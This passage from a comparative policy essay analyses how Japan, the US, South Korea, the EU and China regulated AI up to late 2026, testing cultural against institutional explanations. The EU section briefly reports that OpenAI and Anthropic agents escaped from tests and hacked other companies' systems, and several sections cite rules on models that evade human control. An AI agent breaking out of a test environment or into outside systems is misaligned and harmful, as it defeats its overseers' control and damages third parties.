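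Officials evidently doubt that market access is enough. According to a Kyodo report relayed in ifeng's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), the government wants to be able to act against companies that refuse to discuss a problem after it has happened, and has not decided how to protect Japanese users if the rules cover American developers. At the working group's hearing, Anthropic's Japanese branch supported binding rules for the most advanced models, saying that developers' voluntary efforts were insufficient. Google asked the group to avoid duties that apply before a product's release.

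Small companies are also hard to reach, even Japanese ones. Ichikawa notes that guidelines often don't reach them, and that malicious users will ignore guidelines. Small companies rarely sit on commissions, and many have no famous name to protect or government contract to lose. Habuka adds that start-ups often can't afford much safety work. The pressures Yoshinaga describes are therefore strongest for large companies with long-standing ties to ministries. If deference to authority were the main reason companies comply, small Japanese companies should comply about as much as large ones.

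The new duties would apply only to providers of very capable AI, which would exclude most small companies. The working group also advised caution about extending them to businesses that build on someone else's model. Soft law would still govern nearly everyone who uses AI in Japan.

The bill would replace requests with orders for the few companies it covers. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports that businesses could face inspections and fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order, and that individuals could go to prison for up to a year. The maximum fine is lower than the $1 million that California can impose on developers of the largest models. It would mean little to a company the size of Google, so reputation and access to Japanese customers would probably still matter more.

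## The United States: market-led policy and its reversals

The US government used compulsion against an AI developer five months before Japan's working group proposed it. Donald Trump returned to office promising to get the government out of the industry's way, and he cancelled the reporting duties that Joe Biden had introduced in 2023. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order (a presidential instruction to federal agencies) that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models, a stricter requirement than Biden's reporting duties.

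Slow-moving national values can't by themselves explain two reversals in under three years.

| Date | Federal step | Risks or aims put first | Who drove it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; also discrimination, jobs and privacy | Biden's White House | Reporting duties for the largest models |
| January 2025 | Revocation of that order | Losing the lead in AI; "ideological bias" | Trump, after winning the election | Ended Biden's duties |
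| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Losing the AI race; red tape | Trump's science, AI and security advisers | Recommendations |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | A "patchwork" of state rules | Trump's White House | Lawsuits and funding conditions |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on early access to models | Cyberattacks | Trump's White House, after Anthropic announced Mythos | Voluntary for developers |
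| 12 June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic | Misuse of two models | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Binding on one company |

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden set out eight principles, which covered security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international leadership. He warned about discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. But the new reporting duties he placed on companies concerned a much narrower group of dangers, from models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. Developers didn't need permission to release a model, but if it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, they had to tell the government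 about it, including its results in safety tests and their precautions against theft.

The law Biden used helps explain why the duties were narrower than the list. Congress had given him no AI statute, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. That law is far better suited to addressing bioweapons than biased hiring software. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

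Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he credited the country's lead in AI to its free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit". He made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy and asked his advisers for a plan to achieve it.

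The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) treats AI as a race that the United States must win, as it won the space race. The plan seeks to limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules. It also directs the federal standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks, so some of Biden's priorities disappeared from official documents.

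Journalists mostly covered the plan as a break with Biden. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* that it deepened the split with Biden's focus on safety. That is fair on regulation, but the advisers also called for more work on biosecurity, methods of controlling AI, and testing the most advanced models for national security risks. Some safety advocates gave the plan qualified support, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. The later turn towards controlling powerful models therefore had some basis in the plan, though its call for tests did not suggest that the government would take a product off the market.

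### The turn of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House prepared an order in response and invited AI executives to the signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The version Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical, but it allowed the government 30 days to examine a model before release, while a leaked draft had reportedly allowed 90.

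The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about cyberattacks and does not mention jobs or discrimination. Trump told agencies to strengthen their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could share and fix software flaws. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

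The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a wider shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. It also finds much continuity, because both presidents relied heavily on voluntary testing and cooperation with companies.

The letter to Anthropic was binding. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

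Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of getting around the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common in other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department had often sent such private letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

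Two weeks later, Commerce relaxed the controls, but only for organisations on an approved list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls this arrangement part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security problems. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a general release in July.

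In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, though he concedes that no single step creates a licensing system. His case depends on the threat of government action. OpenAI formally agreed to a request, but it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August and did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models it covered.

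"Licensing" may be too strong a word for one order and one request, because a licensing system normally has published criteria and applies to every company, and neither was true here. But the lack of criteria doesn't make a developer any freer to refuse.

### What could change policy so fast

A change of president explains the first reversal. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by about 1.5 percentage points, and the presidency gives even a narrow winner control of most federal agencies. Policy can therefore reverse completely while the population's values barely change.

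The second reversal happened under the same president, with the same party in charge of Congress, but the technology had changed. Japanese officials also had Mythos in mind when they began revising their plans that summer. Both governments reacted to the same model by putting cyberattacks first, despite their supposedly opposite cultures. Their institutions affected how they reacted. Japan set up a working group and published the outline of a bill, while Washington sent a private letter.

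A feud between Anthropic and the Defense Department may also have played a part. The department had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling it out again. The request to OpenAI, which had just signed its own contract with the department, suggests that the feud was not the whole explanation. Outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered without seeing the government's evidence.

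Market forces explain the earlier deregulation better than the policy change of June 2026. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was reeling, and that some people in it missed Biden's style of regulation. An industry that controlled the government would not have chosen this change. Competition with China doesn't predict the change any better, because it can justify almost any policy. Trump cited the race against rivals when he removed rules in 2025, and the same race can justify keeping powerful models from foreigners.

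The government's method in June looks very much like Japanese administrative guidance. The government made requests to AI companies just after showing that it could block access to their products, much as Japan's trade ministry once threatened Sumitomo Metal's coal imports. American officials did this without any tradition of *wa*, so a simpler explanation that fits both countries is that officials who lack a suitable law use whatever power they already have over a company.

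Vogel's theory of national styles fits this episode poorly, because federal officials have preferred secret tests and private letters for the most advanced models over the detailed public standards he described. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) argues that the June order depends on broad presidential discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and can be sued over the result.

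### Congress, courts and lawsuits

Presidents improvise partly because Congress has not passed an AI safety law. Just Security's analysis of the Anthropic letter suggests that the Commerce Department may be limited to one-off directives unless the government considers broader safety rules. The lack of a law also affects which risks come first. Biden's reporting requirements and Lutnick's letter both relied on national security laws, but a president who wanted to require tests for biased hiring software would have much less legal authority to do so.

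Courts limit presidents and agencies too. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise any regulation of great economic or political importance, so an agency can't easily use an old statute to create a licensing system for AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

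Free speech creates another difficulty. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, count as speech under the Constitution. He still recommends that any licensing system include speech protections. It is also unclear whether the export laws cover chatbots. Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company has "exported" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

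American courts also impose costs that don't appear in a comparison of AI laws. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is more than 2,000 times the maximum fine in Japan's draft law. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. An American company may therefore have strong reasons to be careful even where no regulator oversees it.

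To sue, however, a plaintiff needs an injury and a defendant who plausibly caused it. An author or a bereaved parent can show both, but nobody can sue over a loss of control that hasn't happened yet. A country that leaves AI to the courts will therefore tend to deal with harms to identifiable people before possible disasters, whatever its citizens fear most.

### The states and the fight over pre-emption

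California and New York have passed the main American laws on possible disasters from AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an ambitious safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later. Californian culture had hardly changed in that year, but the bill's requirements had. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits by the state over serious harm, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

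SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The causes it covers include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by AI acting on its own, and models that evade their developer's control. California also adopted Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so part of the policy that Trump revoked in January was back in state law by September.

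New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump ordered his administration to fight state AI laws. Since then, the main dispute in American AI policy has been over pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state law.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers; fines of up to $1 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
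| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules | Would have tied federal AI funds to a halt in state regulation | Dropped from the budget law in July 2025 |
| Trump's order of December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions against state AI laws | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
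| Great American AI Act | Would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of leading developers | Not passed |

Congress has repeatedly refused to override state AI laws. The ten-year ban was part of Trump's main budget bill until the last minute, according to IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders were promoting similar language again by November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That attempt also failed.

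Trump then tried to act without Congress. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" laws, and states with listed laws would lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways their existing powers might override state rules.

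Trump's main complaints were that 50 sets of rules would burden start-ups and that some states were forcing ideology into AI. He cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought might push models into giving false answers. Biden, by contrast, had treated algorithmic discrimination itself as a danger.

The order is weaker than it sounds. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but a president can't make federal law alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase a state AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the group has contested every federal attempt since December 2025. Trump's warning doesn't seem to have deterred states much either. Six months later, more of them were regulating AI, according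 to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Republicans in Congress had helped to delay the order, and its final version was narrower than the first draft. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the draft had set no limits on the federal law Trump wanted. In the final order, he promised not to seek to override state rules on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI. Neither party seems to want to be seen opposing child safety.

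A compromise in June 2026 also failed. Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts offered the industry a pause in state regulation in return for federal oversight. Their 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

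Federalism lets states keep rules that would probably fail in Congress, so "American policy" can refer to either federal or state priorities, which are quite different. A researcher who coded only the federal documents of 2025 would conclude that the country had stopped worrying about losing control of AI, even though California wrote that risk into law the same year.

### Distrust of government and faith in enterprise

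The usual cultural explanation of American AI policy starts from an American creed of liberty, egalitarianism, individualism, populism and laissez-faire, which the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset described in *American Exceptionalism* (1996). On this account, people who distrust the state and admire entrepreneurs would prefer to let companies build AI first and sue them later if something goes wrong, and politicians would offer light regulation because voters want it. Trump's praise for free markets and entrepreneurial spirit in January 2025 fits this account well.

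His advisers' Action Plan fits it less well. They complained that large organisations were slow to adopt AI, partly because of distrust, and wanted the government to help establish a "try-first" culture in American industry. They evidently thought Americans weren't already enthusiastic enough about new technology.

Americans' distrust of Washington has changed too much over time to be a fixed national trait. In 1964, 77% told pollsters that they trusted the federal government to do what is right all or most of the time. By 2025, only 17% did. Distrust also doesn't lead most Americans to oppose AI regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans put safety ahead of innovation and preferred government rules to self-regulation. People who feared state power above all should prefer a public law that courts can review to a secret presidential framework, but Americans have the secret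 framework.

Americans may support safety rules in surveys but not care enough to vote for them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the November midterm elections. When few people base their vote on an issue, politicians can ignore the majority's view and follow donors, party leaders or their own convictions. This explains how policy can differ so much from public opinion, and the explanation doesn't depend on a shared faith in enterprise.

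A more careful version of the cultural argument is that culture limits the policies that parties and events can produce. Resistance to formal licensing is the best example. Biden required reports but no licences, and California and New York did the same. Even when Trump wanted early access to models, he stated in writing that he was not imposing licensing. The Brennan Center (2026) sees his order as an attempt to reconcile dislike of regulation with the recognition that AI poses serious security risks. If Americans didn't mind licensing, none of these governments would have needed to avoid it so carefully.

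But Americans accept licensing for other dangerous things. Companies need federal approval to sell a new drug, build a nuclear power plant or put a new type of airliner into service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licensing powerful AI to a Senate committee in May 2023, and two senators, one from each party, proposed it that September. The constitutional protection of speech and the lack of a statute can explain why the US has no AI licences, without any special national dislike of them. The Commerce Department's use of the word "license" in its June 2026 demand to Anthropic also weakens the idea that culture sets a limit. At most, culture seems to have kept the system informal.

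The next Congress may provide a better test. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and many members want stricter AI rules. Trump could still veto any bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that hopes for light regulation. If both chambers passed a licensing law and only the veto stopped it, the obstacle would be the presidency rather than a shared American value.

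Some cultural theorists would say that the United States contains several cultures, which the two parties roughly represent, and that policy changes when a different one takes power. Kahan's scales were designed to measure such differences among Americans. The contrast between Biden and Trump on discrimination fits this view very well. Biden saw discrimination as a threat to equality, while Trump saw the remedy as a threat to truth and free enterprise.

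Party cultures help to explain why only one side recognises certain risks, such as algorithmic discrimination or "woke" AI. They explain less about the risks that both sides recognise. Biden and Trump both acted against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and both wanted the country to stay ahead in AI. The policy shift in June 2026 happened within one party and went against what many of its supporters in the industry expected. Opposition to pre-emption also comes from both parties. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, sponsored an AI transparency bill in 2026, and Trump's White House opposed it.

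## South Korea, the European Union and China compared

South Korea's parliament passed an AI law with fines five months before Japan's parliament passed one without them. The two countries share much of their cultural history, and South Koreans worry about AI even less than the Japanese do, so a Confucian heritage and a relaxed public are not enough to produce soft law.

### What South Korea's law requires

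South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a decree that fills in the details. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the Act also applies to companies outside the country. Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that the duties cover only three areas.

| Type of AI | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | Healthcare, nuclear safety, hiring, loans | Manage risks, keep a human in charge, explain results |
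| High-performance | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life |
| Generative | Chatbots, image generators | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output |

Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-impact and high-performance, in which case its developer must meet both sets of duties. Korean officials called the safety duties for high-performance AI a world first. The EU had introduced similar duties for the most capable models in August 2025, though it could not yet enforce them. The Korean threshold matches the one Biden and California chose, and few models had reached it when the law took effect, so the safety duties placed little burden on the industry.

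South Korea's penalties are light. Companies can be fined up to 30 million won (about $21,000) if they fail to notify users, fail to appoint a local representative, refuse an inspection or ignore an order to fix a problem, according to AlgeriaTech. Discrimination is not on that list, so a company whose hiring software discriminates would be fined for it only if it ignored an order to fix the problem.

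Even these fines are on hold until at least 22 January 2027. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports a grace period of at least one year for both investigations and fines. AlgeriaTech reports that only fines are paused, leaving the science ministry free to investigate and even suspend services. Both accounts can be right, because the ministry has kept its powers but expects to investigate only in exceptional circumstances, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that promise an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

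The difference in strictness between South Korea and Japan is therefore smaller than it looks, and Japan may soon become the stricter of the two. Japan's draft revision would set a maximum fine of 100 million yen, about 30 times South Korea's, although it would apply to far fewer companies.

### Why South Korea chose binding rules

Party competition doesn't explain South Korea's AI law well. Parliament passed it in December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and 12 days after impeaching him. The governing and opposition parties still agreed on the bill (MLex, *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned*, 2026), and only one member voted against it. The opposition won the presidency in June 2025 and kept the law, whereas Trump scrapped Biden's AI order.

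South Koreans were alarmed by AI-made sexual images, even if they were calm about AI in general. In August 2024 journalists exposed Telegram groups that shared fake sexual images of students and teachers. Within weeks, parliament made it a crime to possess or view such images. The scandal may have made the labelling duty in the AI Basic Act easier to support, but it can't explain the rules on hospitals or nuclear plants.

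Industrial ambition explains more of the law's content. The government wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), and the Act combines support for the industry with basic safety duties. Before the Act took effect, the government renamed the main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. Under an amendment in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

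But Japan had a similar ambition and passed a law without fines, so ambition doesn't explain why South Korea's rules are binding. It better explains why they are weak, since the country's science ministry has said that it would rather promote growth than punish companies, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). Start-ups still complained about vague wording. Amazon's cloud computing business praised South Korea's emphasis on guidance as an example for other countries, as 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*.

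Broad legal tradition doesn't distinguish the two countries either. Both borrowed heavily from German law, and Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945. Their more recent regulatory habits do differ. In the summer of 2023, Japan's privacy regulator issued a warning to OpenAI, while South Korea's fined the company 3.6 million won (about $2,800) over a leak that exposed the data of 687 users in the country. The cases involved different faults, so the comparison is imperfect, but fines were already a normal tool in South Korea. A year earlier, the same regulator had fined Google and Meta about 100 billion won between them.

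It is also easier in South Korea than in Japan to pass a law against harms that haven't happened yet, because any ten members of South Korea's parliament can introduce a bill. A committee merged 19 separate AI bills into the Act. Most Japanese bills that pass must first satisfy the cabinet legal bureau, which demands supporting facts.

These institutional differences are the best available explanation of South Korea's binding rules, and they support Vogel's idea that a country regulates a new hazard much as it regulated earlier ones. But the evidence comes from only two countries, and South Korea's stronger domestic AI companies may also have made clear rules more attractive.

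### The European case for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires chatbots and AI-generated content to be identifiable, and leaves most other AI alone. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own chapter. Parliament and the member states added it to the European Commission's 2021 proposal during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

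The argument from rights starts with the difficulty of challenging discrimination after it happens. If an algorithm rejects a job applicant because of her sex, she may never find out, and she would struggle to prove it in court. The Act therefore makes the developer check for bias before selling the system. A public authority must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, as must anyone who uses one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the law, describes this duty.

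The AI Act takes a precautionary approach that puts the burden of uncertainty on developers. It requires them to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before anyone has proved that it causes harm, instead of leaving injured people to sue afterwards. Critics reply that this delays useful products as well as dangerous ones, and that small companies can least afford the paperwork.

The EU's institutions explain its emphasis on discrimination better than public opinion does. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights has been legally binding since 2009, and its courts have decades of case law on equal treatment. A cultural theorist could fairly answer that the Charter records European values, but politicians and judges gave those values legal force. A law can keep a value on the agenda even when most voters are focused on other issues.

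The EU also passed the Act to build a single market. The legal basis for the Act's 2026 amendments is the EU's power to harmonise national laws for that purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists improving the internal market as the AI Act's first aim. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that the Commission relies on regulation because its budget is small. The EU has to pay for subsidies, whereas companies pay most of the cost of following a rule. On his account, the EU would produce a lot of regulation even if Europeans were no more cautious than anyone else.

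### Was Europe more cautious before AI?

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested Europe's reputation for caution long before the AI Act. They objected that earlier researchers had drawn conclusions about whole countries from famous cases, such as genetically modified food. To avoid this, they collected 403 published lists of risks, merged the duplicates to get 2,878 distinct environmental, health and safety risks, and selected 100 at random.

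For each risk, the researchers compared European and American rules in every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American ones were, and 0 if they were equal or impossible to rank. For example, if Europe had regulated a chemical in 1980 and the United States had matched it in 1990, that risk would score +1 for ten of the 35 years, an average of about 0.29. The average therefore reflected how early each side regulated as well as how strictly. Two of the researchers scored every risk separately and then agreed on a final score, which they weighted by their confidence in it.

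The average across all 100 risks was 0.04 with these weights and −0.02 without them, on a scale from −1 to +1. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, so overall the two sides were equally cautious.

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
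| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The evidence only weakly supports Vogel's claim that Europe overtook the United States after about 1990. The average moved towards Europe, but only by the equivalent of three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Hammitt and colleagues conclude that there are "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation". In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (2002), two of the project's researchers, Wiener and Rogers, had already considered political systems, risk perceptions, protectionism and legal systems as explanations for the mixed pattern, but none fully explained it.

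The method is biased towards finding no difference. The researchers counted missing information as a tie, and they found no rules at all for 12 of the 33 risks they scored as equal throughout. They compared laws as written and ignored enforcement. American records from the 1970s were also easier to find, which could make the United States look stricter in the early years and exaggerate the later shift towards Europe.

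A bigger difficulty for AI is that the random-sample study counted every risk equally, however minor. Vogel studied prominent, politically contested risks, and AI is now certainly one of those. Europe could be stricter about prominent risks and still be average overall. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, who conducted the random-sample study, agreed with Vogel that his book and theirs both helped to set a research agenda. The random-sample result still means that European caution alone cannot explain the AI Act. Some more specific reason has to connect Europe with AI, such as its rights law or its need for common market rules.

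### The Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed the rules that deal most directly with discrimination. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The package has been in force since 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

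| Part of the AI Act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | In force since August 2026; the extra time for some older generative systems ended on 2 December |
| Bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent, and of children | In force since 2 December 2026 |
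| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Due on 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | Due on 2 August 2028, a year late |

The official reason for the delay is practical. Companies were supposed to have detailed technical standards to follow, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published just one standard for high-risk AI. Many member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance.

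Concern about competitiveness also shaped the package. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement, traces it to two reports on Europe's economic weakness and to a 2024 call by EU leaders for a "simplification revolution". The minister who spoke for the member states described the package as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Missing standards would by themselves justify a later date, but they don't explain why the EU also spared machinery makers from applying the Act directly or softened companies' duty to train their staff in AI.

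The amendments also show which values lawmakers still protected under pressure. The new bans cover apps that "undress" people in photographs, and followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban on these apps covers tools made for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such misuse is foreseeable and easy to repeat and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union cites its Charter to justify these limits on business and free expression. The package also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. Lawmakers gave up some privacy to fight discrimination, which suggests that they still care about preventing it.

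Some critics wanted the EU to loosen the Act further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is right that most of the requirements remain. But the delay does affect job applicants, who must rely on older equality and data protection laws until the Act's checks on hiring software begin at the end of 2027. Competitive pressure has changed compliance deadlines much more than the risks the law recognises.

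### The first test of Europe's new powers

The EU is turning to the most powerful models while its rules on hiring software are on hold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korean technology companies expected little extra burden because they already had to follow their own country's law, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026).

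Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents had escaped from tests.

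The EU's law is known for protecting individual rights, but its first big test is about cyberattacks and loss of control. The same dangers prompted the Japanese and US governments to act in 2026, so more capable models explain the EU's new focus better than European values do. Unlike those governments, the EU has a published law to apply, so companies know the maximum fine and can challenge a decision in court.

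### What Chinese rules put first

China has no comprehensive AI law. Since 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has issued narrower rules jointly with other agencies, most of them about the content AI presents to the public.

| Rule | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Register algorithms that could sway public opinion | In force since March 2022 |
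| "Deep synthesis" | Label realistic fakes and check users' identities | In force since January 2023 |
| Generative AI services | Uphold "core socialist values"; pass a security assessment and register | In force since August 2023 |
| Labelling | Put a visible label on AI content and a hidden one in the file | In force since September 2025 |
| Human-like companions | Limit emotional dependence and protect children | In force since July 2026 |
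| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Advice on many risks, including loss of control | Soft law since September 2025 |

In China, registration works as a form of licensing. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first test it and submit the results. Official test requirements published in 2024, which later became a national standard, list 31 risks. The first group covers violations of socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the second covers discrimination. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered nationally.

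The labelling rules also require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels. This helps people recognise fraud and fakes, and helps officials trace where a rumour began.

The rules on AI companions deal with a more personal kind of harm. A draft the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. It would also have forbidden companies to design products to replace users' social lives or make users dependent on them.

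Chinese documents discuss the dangers of frontier AI, but the measures to address them are mostly voluntary. The Governance Framework warns that people could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons and that advanced systems could escape human control. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross. The priorities in these documents look much like Western ones, but the binding rules rank political content far higher, and the test standard for chatbots mainly covers what they tell people.

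### Harmony, party rule or industrial policy?

Chinese leaders have often used the language of Confucian harmony. Hu Jintao made a "harmonious society" an official goal in the 2000s, and internet users soon joked that their censored posts had been "harmonised". Someone who favours a cultural explanation would argue that Chinese people value social order and so expect the state to keep AI from disturbing it.

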